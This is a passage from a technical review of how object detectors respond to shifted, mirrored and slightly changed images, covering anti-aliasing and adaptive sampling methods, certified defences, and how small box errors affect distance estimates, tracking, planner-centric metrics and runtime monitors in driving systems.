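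To reduce aliasing in a strided convolution, Zhang runs the convolution at every position, applies the nonlinearity, then blurs the result before skipping positions. This takes a lot of computation where the grid is large, so he leaves the first strided convolution of ResNet unchanged, and the aliasing in that layer remains.

Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors with a three-by-three blur filter in their ResNet-50 backbones and measured AP variation for shifts of up to one pixel:

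| Detector | AP50 | Gap between best and worst AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 5.1 points |
| RetinaNet with blur | 55.1 | 3.4 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 6.4 points |
| Faster R-CNN with blur | 58.7 | 4.6 points |

The paper reports an improvement of about 30%. But for RetinaNet with blur, it gives a best AP50 of 58.6 and a worst of 51.4, which are 7.2 points apart rather than 3.4, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. The gap in AP averaged over the stricter IoU thresholds also shrank, from 2.2 to 1.4 points, so the blur probably did help RetinaNet.

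The Faster R-CNN figures are consistent, but less encouraging than the 30% alone. The best AP50 fell from 62.1 to 60.9, while the worst rose only from 55.7 to 56.3, so two thirds of the narrowing came from the decline in the best result.

A fixed blur treats the whole grid alike, although leaves contain finer detail than sky. Zou and colleagues add a small convolutional layer that calculates a separate blur filter for each position and each group of feature maps. The weights of every filter are positive and add up to 1, so it can only average neighbouring values. After training, the filters blur strongly where the detail is fine and weakly elsewhere. The results for Mask R-CNN on pairs of random windows were:

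| Backbone | AP for boxes | Boxes with a match above 0.9 IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.1 | 65.1% |
| Fixed blur | 40.9 | 68.8% |
| Adaptive blur | 41.4 | 69.8% |

The adaptive filter reduced the share of unmatched boxes from 34.9% to 30.2%, a drop of about 13%. Blurring alone may not be able to reduce it further, because the two windows also contain different scenery at their edges. Both filters made this detector more accurate, so a developer who doesn't care about shifts might still want them.

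### Finer grids

CenterNet's output grid has a stride of 4. Manfredi and Wang added two layers that enlarge it to one output point per pixel. The gap in AP50 fell only from 8.1 to 7.6 points, AP dropped from 34.6 to 33.4, and the network had 16 times as many output points to train.

Removing the strides inside the backbone would remove the cause of the aliasing. If every layer calculated its output at every pixel, the features would follow any whole-pixel shift exactly, except near the border. But a grid that now has a stride of 32 would have 1,024 times as many points, and Zhang says that removing the strides would take a great deal of computation and memory.

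### Penalising disagreement during training

Another approach keeps the network as it is and adds a penalty to the training objective. *Consisaug* does this for flips, using two copies of a polyp detector. One copy, the student, receives an image, and the other, the teacher, receives its flipped version. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. For each pair of corresponding boxes, the penalty is

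L = ¼ [(t_x + t′_x)² + (t_y − t′_y)² + (t_w − t′_w)² + (t_h − t′_h)²]

where the primes mark the outputs for the flipped image. The first term has a plus sign because a flip reverses the horizontal offset. If the detector gives −0.03 for the car in the original and +0.05 in the flipped copy, that term is 0.02². A second penalty compares the class probabilities.

With this training, AP50 on the largest polyp dataset rose from 51.0% to 54.0% for YOLOv5, from 51.5% to 52.7% for SSD and from 46.8% to 50.4% for DETR. *Consisaug* does not report whether the boxes agreed better after a flip. The nearest evidence is from Bökman and Kahl's classifiers, where a similar penalty reduced the difference after a flip from 0.28 to 0.06.

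A penalty acts only on the training images, so the detector may still violate the relation on other images. A network that always outputs zeros would avoid the penalty, so training still needs the ordinary objective. The developer has to decide how to weight the two.

### Letting the content select the phase

Adaptive polyphase sampling makes the strided layer itself equivariant. Instead of always keeping the same positions, the method in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* selects them afresh for each image:

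1. Split the feature grid into four smaller grids, one for each sampling phase.
2. Square all the values in each small grid, across all feature maps, and add them up.
3. Keep the small grid with the largest total and discard the other three.

In one dimension there are only two phases. Here is a row that moves one place to the right at a time:

| Row | Positions 1, 3, 5 | Positions 2, 4, 6 | Kept |
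|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 5 9 0 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 9 0 | 0 9 0 |
| 0 0 0 5 9 0 | 0 0 9 | 0 5 0 | 0 0 9 |
| 0 0 0 0 5 9 | 0 0 5 | 0 0 9 | 0 0 9 |

An ordinary layer would keep the second column, in which the 9 appears and disappears. The adaptive layer always keeps the 9.

This method is exact for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge return at the other. Such a shift only moves values, so the small grids are the same as before, apart from their order and possibly a circular shift of their own. The sum of squares does not depend on position, so the method selects the same grid. Any function that acts on each value separately also gives the same results, so the nonlinearity does not undermine this method, although it does undermine blurring.

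The rule fails if two phases have exactly the same total. In versions that combined the method with a blur, this happened for two of 50,000 ImageNet images with one filter and ten with another.

The consistency requires no training and extends to unfamiliar images. On upside-down test images, a ResNet-18 with adaptive sampling still gave the same label after every circular shift. The share of matching labels dropped from 98.2% to 89.2% for a network with blur filters, and from 97.8% to 84.9% for one trained on shifted images.

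### What a detector would need as well

The second and third rows of the table give the same output, 0 0 9, although the object has moved by one position. A classifier benefits from this, but a detector would put the box in the same place both times. It also needs to record which phase each layer kept. With five stride-2 layers, grid point n lies at pixel

32n + m₁ + 2m₂ + 4m₃ + 8m₄ + 16m₅

where each m is 0 or 1, depending on the phase that layer kept. The anchors have to move by the same amount. Anchors fixed at multiples of 32 would ignore an offset of up to 31 pixels.

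Detectors that pass coarse grids back to finer ones, such as RetinaNet, would also have to return the coarse values to the right positions. Chaman and Dokmanić (2021), in *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling*, solve this problem for networks whose output is an image. Their enlarging layer returns each value to the phase it came from. Gabot and colleagues explain that the layer fills the other positions with zeros, and a blur then smooths out the gaps. Gabot and colleagues use a version from *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), in which a small network learns to select the phase instead of always taking the one with the largest sum of squares. Their tests cover classifying, reconstructing and labelling radar images, but not drawing boxes.

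Real borders take away the exactness. When a camera turns, one edge of the picture disappears and new scenery enters at the other. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* compares the two situations for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. The percentages are the shares of labels that stayed the same after shifts of up to three pixels:

| Network | Circular shifts | Cropped shifts, zero padding |
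|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Blur with five weights | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 95.1% |
| Both | 100% | 96.3% |

With realistic borders, adaptive sampling did no better than the blur for this network, although combining them helped a little. One weakness is that each layer selects a single phase for the whole grid. Suppose the totals for two phases are 810 and 805, and new scenery at the edge adds 10 to the second. The layer then switches phase everywhere, including around a car in the middle of the frame. Padding can also cause a switch.

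Circular shifts are also an awkward standard for boxes because they can split a car across opposite edges of the frame, so that no single box fits it. For cars that stay whole, NMS would preserve exact equivariance, but it can magnify small score changes caused by a real border.

### Transformers and fractions of a pixel

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to each part of a vision transformer that depends on a fixed grid. Their network divides the image into patches in every possible way and keeps the division whose tokens have the largest total. It places the attention windows similarly and uses adaptive sampling when it merges tokens. They also measure the distance between tokens around a circle, so the first and last tokens in a row count as neighbours. With these changes, four designs, including Swin, were 100% consistent under circular shifts.

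Selecting a phase does not help with a half-pixel shift, because the shifted image contains values that were not in the original. Michaeli and Soudry compared adaptive sampling with an alias-free design, using XCiT, a transformer with about 26 million parameters. Consistency is again the share of labels that a random circular shift leaves unchanged.

| Version | Accuracy | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts | Training time |
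|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version filters out detail too fine for the smaller grid before it shrinks a grid. It also enlarges the grid before each nonlinearity so that the grid can represent the sharp corners the nonlinearity creates, then filters those corners out and shrinks the grid again.

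Attention needed a different form. Write q_i(n), k_i(n) and v_i(n) for the three sets of features that attention calculates at each token position n. The new layer first adds up products over all positions and then uses the totals as mixing weights:

c_ij = Σ k_i(n) v_j(n), summed over n

output_j(n) = Σ c_ij q_i(n), summed over i

A circular shift only reorders the terms of the first sum, so the weights stay the same and the output shifts with q. Michaeli and Soudry prove that this also holds for shifts by a fraction of a token, provided the features contain no detail too fine for the grid to represent. Their XCiT layer is a variant in which the fixed weights are computed from q and k and mix the features v.

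The remaining half a percent comes mainly from the nonlinearity, which still creates a little aliasing. A polynomial nonlinearity would make the layer exact, but using one lowered accuracy considerably. When shifts moved part of the scene out of the frame, the alias-free version was the most robust of the transformers tested, though not perfect. It takes seven times as long to train.

*Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) shows that some normalization layers, which rescale features, are exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts but create aliasing under continuous shifts.

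More recently, Singh and colleagues proposed replacing the strided step. Their method describes each feature grid with smooth patterns centred on the grid's largest value, then uses these patterns to build the smaller grid. They prove that the description does not change under circular shifts, and their classifiers were 100% consistent on three collections of small images. However, centring removes the object's position, so a detector would have to store it separately.

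### Averaging over transformed copies

For flips, there is an exact method that works with an existing detector and needs no retraining. It runs the detector on the image and on its mirror image, then averages the raw outputs before NMS. Let R be the flip and R′ the matching change to the output grid, which reverses the order of the grid points and the sign of every t_x. The averaged detector is

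A(x) = ½ [D(x) + R′D(Rx)]

Flipping twice restores both the image and the output grid, so for the mirrored image

A(Rx) = ½ [D(Rx) + R′D(x)] = R′ · ½ [R′D(Rx) + D(x)] = R′A(x)

Suppose the detector gives a t_x of −0.03 for the car in the original and +0.05 in the mirror image. Averaging each image's value with the negated value from the other gives ½(−0.03 − 0.05) = −0.04 for the original and ½(0.05 + 0.03) = +0.04 for the mirror image, as the relation requires. Rounding does not break the relation if each run is repeatable, because both averages use the same two runs and a computer gets the same result adding two numbers in either order.

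Every grid point must have a counterpart at its mirrored position. For a ResNet backbone with a coarsest stride of 32, the input width must therefore again be 32a + 1. At a width of 1280, the grid points lie at pixels 0, 32, ..., 1248, so reversing their order would mean averaging outputs from points 31 pixels apart.

Pooling the final boxes avoids this condition. A developer can flip the mirror image's boxes back, add them to the original image's boxes, and run NMS on the combined set. Mirroring the input mirrors this set, whatever the width, so the result is equivariant apart from tied scores and rounding.

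Neither method makes the boxes correct. If an anchor lies between two cars and each run fits it to a different car, the averaged box may fit neither car. Pooling keeps false detections from both runs.

Shifts are harder because repeating a shift does not lead back to the start. Manfredi and Wang pooled the boxes from four copies of each image, shifted by 0 or 1 pixel horizontally and vertically. If the photograph moves one pixel to the right, the horizontal shifts become 1 and 2, and only half the copies are the same as before. For exact equivariance away from the border, the average has to include every sampling phase. That means running the detector 1,024 times for a largest stride of 32, and 16,384 times for RetinaNet's stride of 128.

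Manfredi and Wang did not measure whether four copies made the boxes steadier, but they did measure accuracy:

| Detector | AP, one run | AP, four shifts pooled | AP, best shift for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| CenterNet | 34.6 | 35.6 | 36.3 |

The gains of 0.2 to 1.0 points require four times the computation. Manfredi and Wang conclude that the lack of equivariance may be "an exploitable property" rather than just a defect, and that better ways of using it may exist. The four copies do act somewhat like four detectors that make different mistakes. But the last column depends on using the true boxes to choose shifts, so it isn't a realistic target. A perfectly equivariant detector would gain nothing from the extra copies, so exploiting the variation and removing it are competing aims. RetinaNet's gain of 0.2 points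 from four runs is little reason to prefer exploiting it.

### From testing to proof

Formal guarantees for detectors exist, but they mostly concern small changes to pixel values. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, presented what they believe was the first certified defence for object detectors. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy and returns the median of each box coordinate. Suppose someone then alters the image by at most ε, measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. For noise with a standard deviation of σ, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original noisy results:

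lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. So if the middle 68% of the noisy runs put the car's left edge between 198 and 203, no alteration of that size can move the median outside this range. (In practice, a finite number of runs adds some statistical uncertainty.)

A one-pixel shift changes an image far more than such a bound allows, even though the two pictures look the same to a person. Chiang and colleagues illustrate their certificates with an ε of 0.36. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting a vertical edge 40 pixels high with a brightness step of 0.5 changes 40 values by 0.5 each. That edge alone contributes an ℓ2 distance of √(40 × 0.25), or about 3.2, in a single colour channel.

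Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) calculate worst-case IoU directly in *Verification for Object Detection*. Existing tools first compute the range each box coordinate can take when the image changes within given limits. Their method then finds the exact minimum IoU for any set of ranges. If all four edges of the car's box can move by up to two pixels, the worst case is the smallest possible box, (202, 302, 258, 338), with an IoU of 2016/2400, or 0.84.

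The calculation was tested on small networks that each find a single object, either a handwritten digit or an airport runway, under changes in noise, brightness and contrast. It assumes that the true box stays still, so it would have to let that box move before it could handle shifts. Full detectors are harder still. *LipSSD*, from 2026, describes certified defences for detection as "still at an early stage" and names box regression, IoU matching and NMS as obstacles. Its method limits how strongly pixel changes can affect the class scores but leaves the part that predicts the boxes unrestricted.

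Whole-pixel shifts of a single image can be checked exhaustively, because there are only finitely many. A tester can place the image on a canvas, run the detector at every position up to 15 pixels across and down, and compare all 256 results. If none violates the relation, the test proves that it holds for that image, detector and set of shifts. Checking a flip takes one extra run. Fractional-pixel shifts and resizing factors vary continuously, so testing some values doesn't prove that the relation holds for those in between.

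The proof also does not cover the next frame. There are 256^2,764,800 possible 1280-by-720 colour images with 256 levels per channel, too many to verify one by one, so a guarantee for all of them has to come from the structure of the network.

Longa and Henriques (2024), in *Unsupervised Object Detection with Theoretical Guarantees*, build a translation-equivariant network that finds objects without labels. A convolutional encoder produces one map per object, and a smooth peak-finding function turns each map into a pair of coordinates. The second half draws a blurred dot at each pair of coordinates, and a convolutional decoder rebuilds the image from the dots. The network is trained only to reproduce the original image. Because the output of each half shifts with its input, the coordinates have to move with the objects.

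Longa and Henriques prove that the distance between the coordinates and the object's true centre is at most

Δ = min(s_e/2 + s_o/2 − 1, s_d/2 − s_o/2 + Δ_G)

Here s_o is the size of the object, s_e and s_d are the widths of the image patches that a single point of the encoder and of the decoder can cover, and Δ_G is a random term from the width of the dot. The first expression describes an encoder that responds when its patch overlaps only the outermost pixel of the object. The second describes a dot at the greatest distance from the object that the decoder can still use. Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit.

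With a 9-pixel object, a 9-pixel encoder patch and a 25-pixel decoder patch, the first expression gives 8 pixels and the second gives 8 plus the random term. This guarantee is loose, because a 9-pixel box shifted sideways by 8 pixels has an IoU of 1/17 with the correct box.

The proof requires that the network reconstruct the objects in the right places, that each object appear in at least two positions in the training images, and that no image contain two identical objects. An image of a street with two identical traffic lights violates the last condition. The method also returns points rather than boxes, and its basic form requires the background used in training.

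In computer-generated scenes with three coloured spheres, all of the network's errors stayed within the bound (allowing two standard deviations for the random term). The bound held for 78.4% of errors from CutLER, a detector that also learns without labels, and 43.5% of those from Segment Anything, a general-purpose system for outlining objects. Longa and Henriques note that these two systems also usually had small errors, but nothing limits how large their occasional mistakes can be.

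## Do these violations matter for driving?

A driving system turns the detector's boxes into positions and speeds, smooths these over time, and often combines them with measurements from other sensors before it plans a path. An error in a box can shrink or grow at each of these steps.

### From box height to distance

In the image from a camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object of height H at distance Z is fH/Z pixels high. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and the car ahead is 1.5 metres high. If its box is h pixels high, the distance is

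Z = 1500 / h

| True distance | Correct box height | Estimate, box one pixel too short | Estimate, box one pixel too tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 10.1 m | 9.9 m |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 51.7 m | 48.4 m |
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 107.1 m | 93.8 m |

*Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Reddy and Liu, 2026) derives from the same formula that the relative error in distance equals the relative error in height. One pixel is 3.3% of the height of a 30-pixel box and 6.7% of the height of a 15-pixel box, so when the distance doubles, a one-pixel error causes twice the relative error and four times the error in metres. The paper's system measures the characters on licence plates up to about 10 metres away, but the geometry is the same for any object of known height.

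Differences in vehicle height can cause larger distance errors than a one-pixel error in the box. If the vehicle ahead is 1.8 metres high and the system assumes 1.5, it underestimates the distance by 17%, however far away the vehicle is. But that percentage stays constant while the system follows one vehicle, so it does not make the vehicle seem to jump.

The kind of box error also matters. A box of the right size that sits one pixel too far to the left gives the correct distance and shifts the car's estimated position sideways by Z/1000, or 5 centimetres at 50 metres. Errors in height are far more harmful but barely change the usual scores. A box that grows from 30 to 31 pixels in height and keeps its width has an IoU of 0.97 with the original, so it passes even the 0.9 threshold that Zou and colleagues used.

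### A car that only seems to approach

Suppose the car ahead stays 50 metres away, but its box grows from 30 to 31 pixels between two frames 0.1 seconds apart. The estimated distance drops by 1.6 metres, so the car appears to be approaching at 16 metres per second, or 58 km/h. At 100 metres, growth from 15 to 16 pixels gives a false closing speed of 62.5 metres per second, or 225 km/h.

Warning systems often work with the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Ke, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Edge Computing for Real-Time Near-Crash Detection for Smart Transportation Applications*, calculate it directly from the boxes in dashcam video. Because Z·h = fH does not change over time, its derivative is zero:

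(dZ/dt)·h + Z·(dh/dt) = 0

time to collision = −Z / (dZ/dt) = h / (dh/dt)

Time to collision is the height of the box divided by its rate of growth, so it does not depend on the focal length or the height of the car. A detector that always draws its boxes 10% too tall gives the wrong distance but the right time to collision, because the height and its rate of growth are both 10% too large. A one-pixel jump in height does not cancel in this way. Over 0.1 seconds, it is a growth rate of 10 pixels per second, which gives a time to collision of about 3 seconds for the car at 50 metres and 1.5 seconds for the car at 100 metres. Reddy and Liu's system issues a caution at 2.4 seconds and an urgent warning at 1.5 seconds, so with these thresholds and no filtering, a one-pixel jump could trigger an urgent warning about a car that is not approaching.

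### What filters and other sensors remove

Real systems do not compare just two frames. Ke and colleagues found that the true change in size between neighbouring video frames was often lost in the noise of the boxes, and that an approaching object's box could even shrink. They fit a straight line to the box heights from 10 to 15 frames, about half a second of video, and use its slope as the growth rate. If the height errors are independent with a standard deviation of σ, and n frames are Δt apart, the standard deviation of the slope is

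σ / (Δt · √(n(n² − 1)/12))

With errors of half a pixel at 24 frames per second, the typical error in the estimated rate of change is 17 pixels per second over two frames and 1.0 over twelve. For the car at 50 metres, using twelve frames instead of two reduces the typical error in closing speed from 28 metres per second to 1.7.

Ke and colleagues rely mainly on the box's height, because a turning car's box changes width without any change in distance. But when an oncoming car leaves the frame, its visible part can get taller and narrower at once, and height alone would then suggest a near-crash. Their rule therefore requires both height and width to grow.

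Reddy and Liu smooth distances with a Kalman filter, which predicts each new distance from the previous distance and speed and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. The filter's measurement standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, so distant measurements count for less. Suppose that for the car at 100 metres, the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the measurement 7 metres. Then K is 1/50, and a false jump of 7 metres in the measurement moves the estimate by only 14 centimetres. The filter also ignores closing speeds below 0.08 metres per second. Smoothing delays the response when the car ahead really does brake, because the first measurements that show the braking also get little weight.

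Radar and laser scanners measure distance directly. A common way to combine sensors is to weight each estimate by 1 divided by its variance, as Reddy and Liu do with their own distance estimates. If the camera's distance is uncertain by 7 metres and a radar's by half a metre, the camera gets about 0.5% of the weight, and its 7-metre error shifts the result by less than 4 centimetres. But Reddy and Liu point out that radar locates objects poorly from side to side and may not show which lane a vehicle is in. The box still helps to show this, so a missing box is harder to replace than an inaccurate one. A vehicle with only cameras has no radar or laser measurement to reduce the effect of the camera's distance error.

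Averaging over time works only if the errors change from frame to frame, and errors from aliasing may change slowly. In the forum test of YOLOv8, confidence rose and fell with a period of 32 pixels. Suppose box height varies similarly, by half a pixel either way, and the car moves across the image by one pixel per frame. Twelve frames then cover about a third of the period, and the fitted line can show a false closing speed of up to 3.4 metres per second at 50 metres. The time to collision would be about 15 seconds, too long to trigger a warning, although the system might brake slightly when it doesn't need to. The half-pixel figure is a guess, since the forum test did not track box heights.

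### Flicker and lasting misses

Trackers also bridge short gaps in detection. The system that Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) tested in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* starts a track after one detection and deletes it only after one second without another. Reddy and Liu's system keeps a plate's track for 12 frames after detection fails.

At ten frames per second, a detector has to miss a car ten times in a row to lose it for a full second. If it misses the car in each frame independently with a 20% chance, the chance of missing it in any given ten frames is about one in ten million. This calculation doesn't apply if the misses share a cause. Alsallakh and colleagues found a blind spot that stayed in the same band of the frame, so a traffic light that stays in that band can remain undetected.

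Misses caused by the sampling phase are probably shorter. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, tilting the camera by 0.06 degrees moves a distant car by a whole pixel in the image, and an ordinary road shakes a camera more than that. The car therefore appears at different phases over time, and the detector is likely to find it at some of them. But a tracker cannot fill in misses that occur before the first detection. At 50 km/h, or 14 metres per second, the vehicle carrying the camera travels 1.4 metres during every tenth of a second of delay.

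### Errors that leave the plan unchanged

A detector can miss a parked car behind a fence for a minute without affecting the drive. Accuracy scores count that miss like any other, so researchers have tried to measure errors by their effect on the planner, the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's path.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network as a planner on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. From a map and the boxes of the past two seconds, it predicts how likely the vehicle is to be in each 0.3-metre cell of the surroundings at a series of moments over the next four seconds. They run it once with the true boxes, which gives probabilities p(x), and once with the detector's boxes, which gives q(x). Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

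PKL = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

summed over all cells and future moments. It is 0 if the detector is perfect. In a simplified case with two options, suppose the planner gives "continue" a probability of 0.9 and "stop" 0.1. A false box in the lane changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, and PKL is 1.15. A missed car in a distant car park changes them to 0.89 and 0.11, and PKL is about 0.0005.

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and orientation. When they removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL got worse if those vehicles were close or fast, while NDS hardly changed. One leading detector's worst error was a false box just in front of the vehicle, which made a truck ahead seem to be reversing. In the scene with the best PKL, the same detector reported several nonexistent pedestrians,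 but the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light and the plan stayed the same.

To test PKL against human judgement, participants were shown pairs of error sets for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. The 75 scenes were chosen because PKL and NDS disagreed on them, and 79% of the 730 responses agreed with PKL. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a change in the path is a poor measure of harm. A false obstacle may cause a long but safe detour, while a small error in a real obstacle's position may cause a slight swerve that ends in a collision. They consider a planner that assigns each action a utility for how good its result would be in each possible situation, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. In their account, an error matters to the extent that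 it reduces the best action's advantage over another.

In the paper's example, a vehicle 2 metres wide is in the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A cone stands between 2 and 3 metres left of centre, but the detector places it between 0 and 1 metre left. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, and braking hard has a utility of −5.

| Where the cone seems to be | Continue | Brake hard | Advantage of continuing |
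|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m left (true) | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 0 to 1 m left | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 to 3 m right | 0 | −5 | 5 |

The detector's 2-metre error reduces the advantage by 10 and makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. The last row, which is not in Li and Yang's example, shows that a 5-metre error can be harmless. Li and Yang prove that any error splits into a planning-critical part, which changes the comparison between two actions, and a planning-invariant part, which does not. The critical part makes up a third of the 2-metre error's squared size. Their score, TIP, is the largest loss of advantage across all the actions the planner considered.

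The effect of a miss also depends on the vehicle's stopping distance. In one test, a vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second needed about 30 metres to stop. TIP rated a missed obstacle at 30 metres as worse than one at 20 or 25, whereas PKL rated the nearest missed obstacle as the worst. TIP gave the nearer misses less weight because the vehicle would have hit those obstacles even if it had detected them.

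Ten drivers judged which error was worse in 258 pairs of scenes that TIP and another score ranked differently. Their judgments matched TIP's ranking in 82% of the comparisons with NDS, 66% of those with a score that gives more weight to nearby objects, and 61% of those with PKL. Li and Yang also followed a laser-based detector through 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor TIP improved significantly after the seventh round, so more accurate boxes did not necessarily improve the plans. PKL and TIP both depend on the planner, and an error that is harmless with one planner may be harmful with another.

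### Small errors that cause collisions

Sadeghi and colleagues looked for the opposite case, in which the boxes score well but the vehicle crashes. They worked in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two planners and five traffic scenarios. Instead of altering images, they altered the list of vehicles that the tracker and planner receive:

1. Hide one vehicle for the whole run. If this causes a collision, that vehicle matters.
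2. Shorten the gap step by step until it is only just long enough to cause a collision.
3. Replace some of the missed detections with detections that are slightly displaced or rotated. Keep the change only if the perception score rises and the collision still happens.

The table shows results from a search that used a version of NDS with an extra penalty for long gaps. All five runs ended in a collision.

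| Scenario | Detections missed | Detections kept | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Overtaking | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
| Left turn | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |

Most of the errors in the study scored above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's results on real scenes. In four of the five runs above, the mean position error was between 5 and 21 centimetres. For the 1.5-metre-high car, one pixel of box height corresponds to 7 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, so a slightly unsteady box could easily produce errors of this size.

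The timing of the errors is much less ordinary. The search placed them when the vehicles were closest, and in some cases moved the false positions step by step so that the tracker followed them. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until 100 random samples of realistic errors in each scenario caused no collision. Small random changes to the harmful errors also usually prevented the collision. The results show that a high perception score does not guarantee a safe plan, but not how often such errors occur on the road. The errors also did not come from shifted, mirrored or resized images.

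### Nearly identical video frames

On the road, a detector receives a stream of slightly different images, and two studies measured how steady it is on such a stream.

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of more than a thousand videos, together with up to ten frames before and ten after it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Human reviewers removed frames that looked noticeably different, about a fifth of the total. The researchers then replaced each original frame with the neighbour on which the detector did worst:

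| Detector | mAP on original frames | mAP on worst neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 (on a subset of the videos) | 79.4 | 63.7 |

The drop was still 11 to 12 points for the two Faster R-CNN detectors when only the box had to be right. Like AP variation, this is a worst case, here chosen from about 20 frames, so a typical neighbouring frame would cause a smaller drop.

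*Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Tung, Goel and colleagues, 2022) compared every pair of consecutive frames in 11 videos of streets and other public places. Its consistency score is the share of objects visible in both frames that the detector either found twice or missed twice. For Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD, the score ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. In one pair of frames taken 0.03 seconds apart, Mask R-CNN found a man but missed a woman in the first frame, and did the reverse in the second.

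At 30 frames per second, a detector with 97.1% consistency switches between finding and missing an average object about once a second, and one with 83.2% switches about five times a second. Trackers can bridge gaps this short. The score doesn't capture long gaps, because an object missed in every frame counts as perfectly consistent. Tung and colleagues used a confidence cut-off of 0.7, so some of the switches probably come from small changes in confidence around that value.

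Consecutive frames differ by more than a shift. Objects turn, light and focus change, sensor noise is new in every frame, and video compression leaves different traces. Sharpening and recompressing the frames raised Faster R-CNN's consistency by 5.1 percentage points, which suggests that image quality causes part of the problem. Neither study separates these causes from the shift itself. (Tung and colleagues also tried flipping every frame, but they compared flipped frames only with each other, so this does not test the mirror relation.)

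### Violations as warnings

A violation might be useful to a driving system even if it does no harm. Yang and Patras found that mirror error correlated with true error for body joints and facial landmarks, so disagreement between predictions for an image and its mirror image could flag images on which a system is likely to be wrong.

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, built a monitor of this kind for networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. Mirroring the road should reverse the steering, so the monitor calculates

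u = |−(steering for the original) − (steering for the mirrored image)|

If the network steers 0.30 to the right on the original and 0.22 to the left on the mirrored image, u is 0.08. The monitor combines the values from the last ten frames, giving more weight to recent ones, and raises an alarm when the result is more than 10% above the highest value from a set of normal drives. Four other relations require the steering to stay almost the same when the image is darkened, blurred, made noisy or changed in contrast.

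The tests used a small rover that followed coloured tape on two indoor tracks, and a simulated car. In the failure tests, each vehicle eventually left its lane, and the monitor had to raise an alarm before then. These are the results for mirroring:

| Situation | Rover, track 1 | Rover, track 2 | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures after image filters, or bad weather in the simulator | 35% | 65% | 54% |
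| Failures after physical changes, such as an obstacle or a flashlight | 44% | 56% | not tested |
| Failures of badly trained networks | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| False alarms in normal driving | 0% | 10% | 20% |

On the rover, mirroring caught more failures than any other relation. The perfect result for badly trained networks is partly due to their taking longer to fail, as Ayerdi and colleagues suggest. Those networks drove for 20 to 40 seconds before leaving the track, compared with 5 to 7 seconds after a filter was switched on. In the simulator, the contrast relation caught 88% of the failures of badly trained networks, about twice as many as mirroring. An alternative monitor, which checks whether an image resembles the training images, caught all the weather failures in the simulator with a false-alarm rate of 17%.

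Checking the mirror relation takes only one extra run of the network per frame, so it is practical on a small computer. But a false alarm on every tenth lap would be a nuisance if each one stopped the car. The results also concern a single steering command, whereas a detector returns many boxes that may disagree in different ways.

In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) compare the boxes a detector predicts on nine copies of the same image, each with slightly altered brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness, blur or noise. For each pair of copies, they match the boxes one to one, keep the matches with an IoU above 0.5 and average those IoUs. The image's score is the average over all pairs. They leave out shifts, flips and resizing so that the objects stay in the same place in every copy.

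One test used the score to pick the better of two detectors on each of 1,000 KITTI images, then checked each choice against hand-drawn boxes. The score and the boxes agreed 95% of the time, but this counts only the 130 images where both showed a clear difference between the detectors. For another pair of detectors, one trained briefly and one much longer, agreement was 73% on 217 images. Three simpler signals, including average confidence, agreed with the boxes only about half the time.

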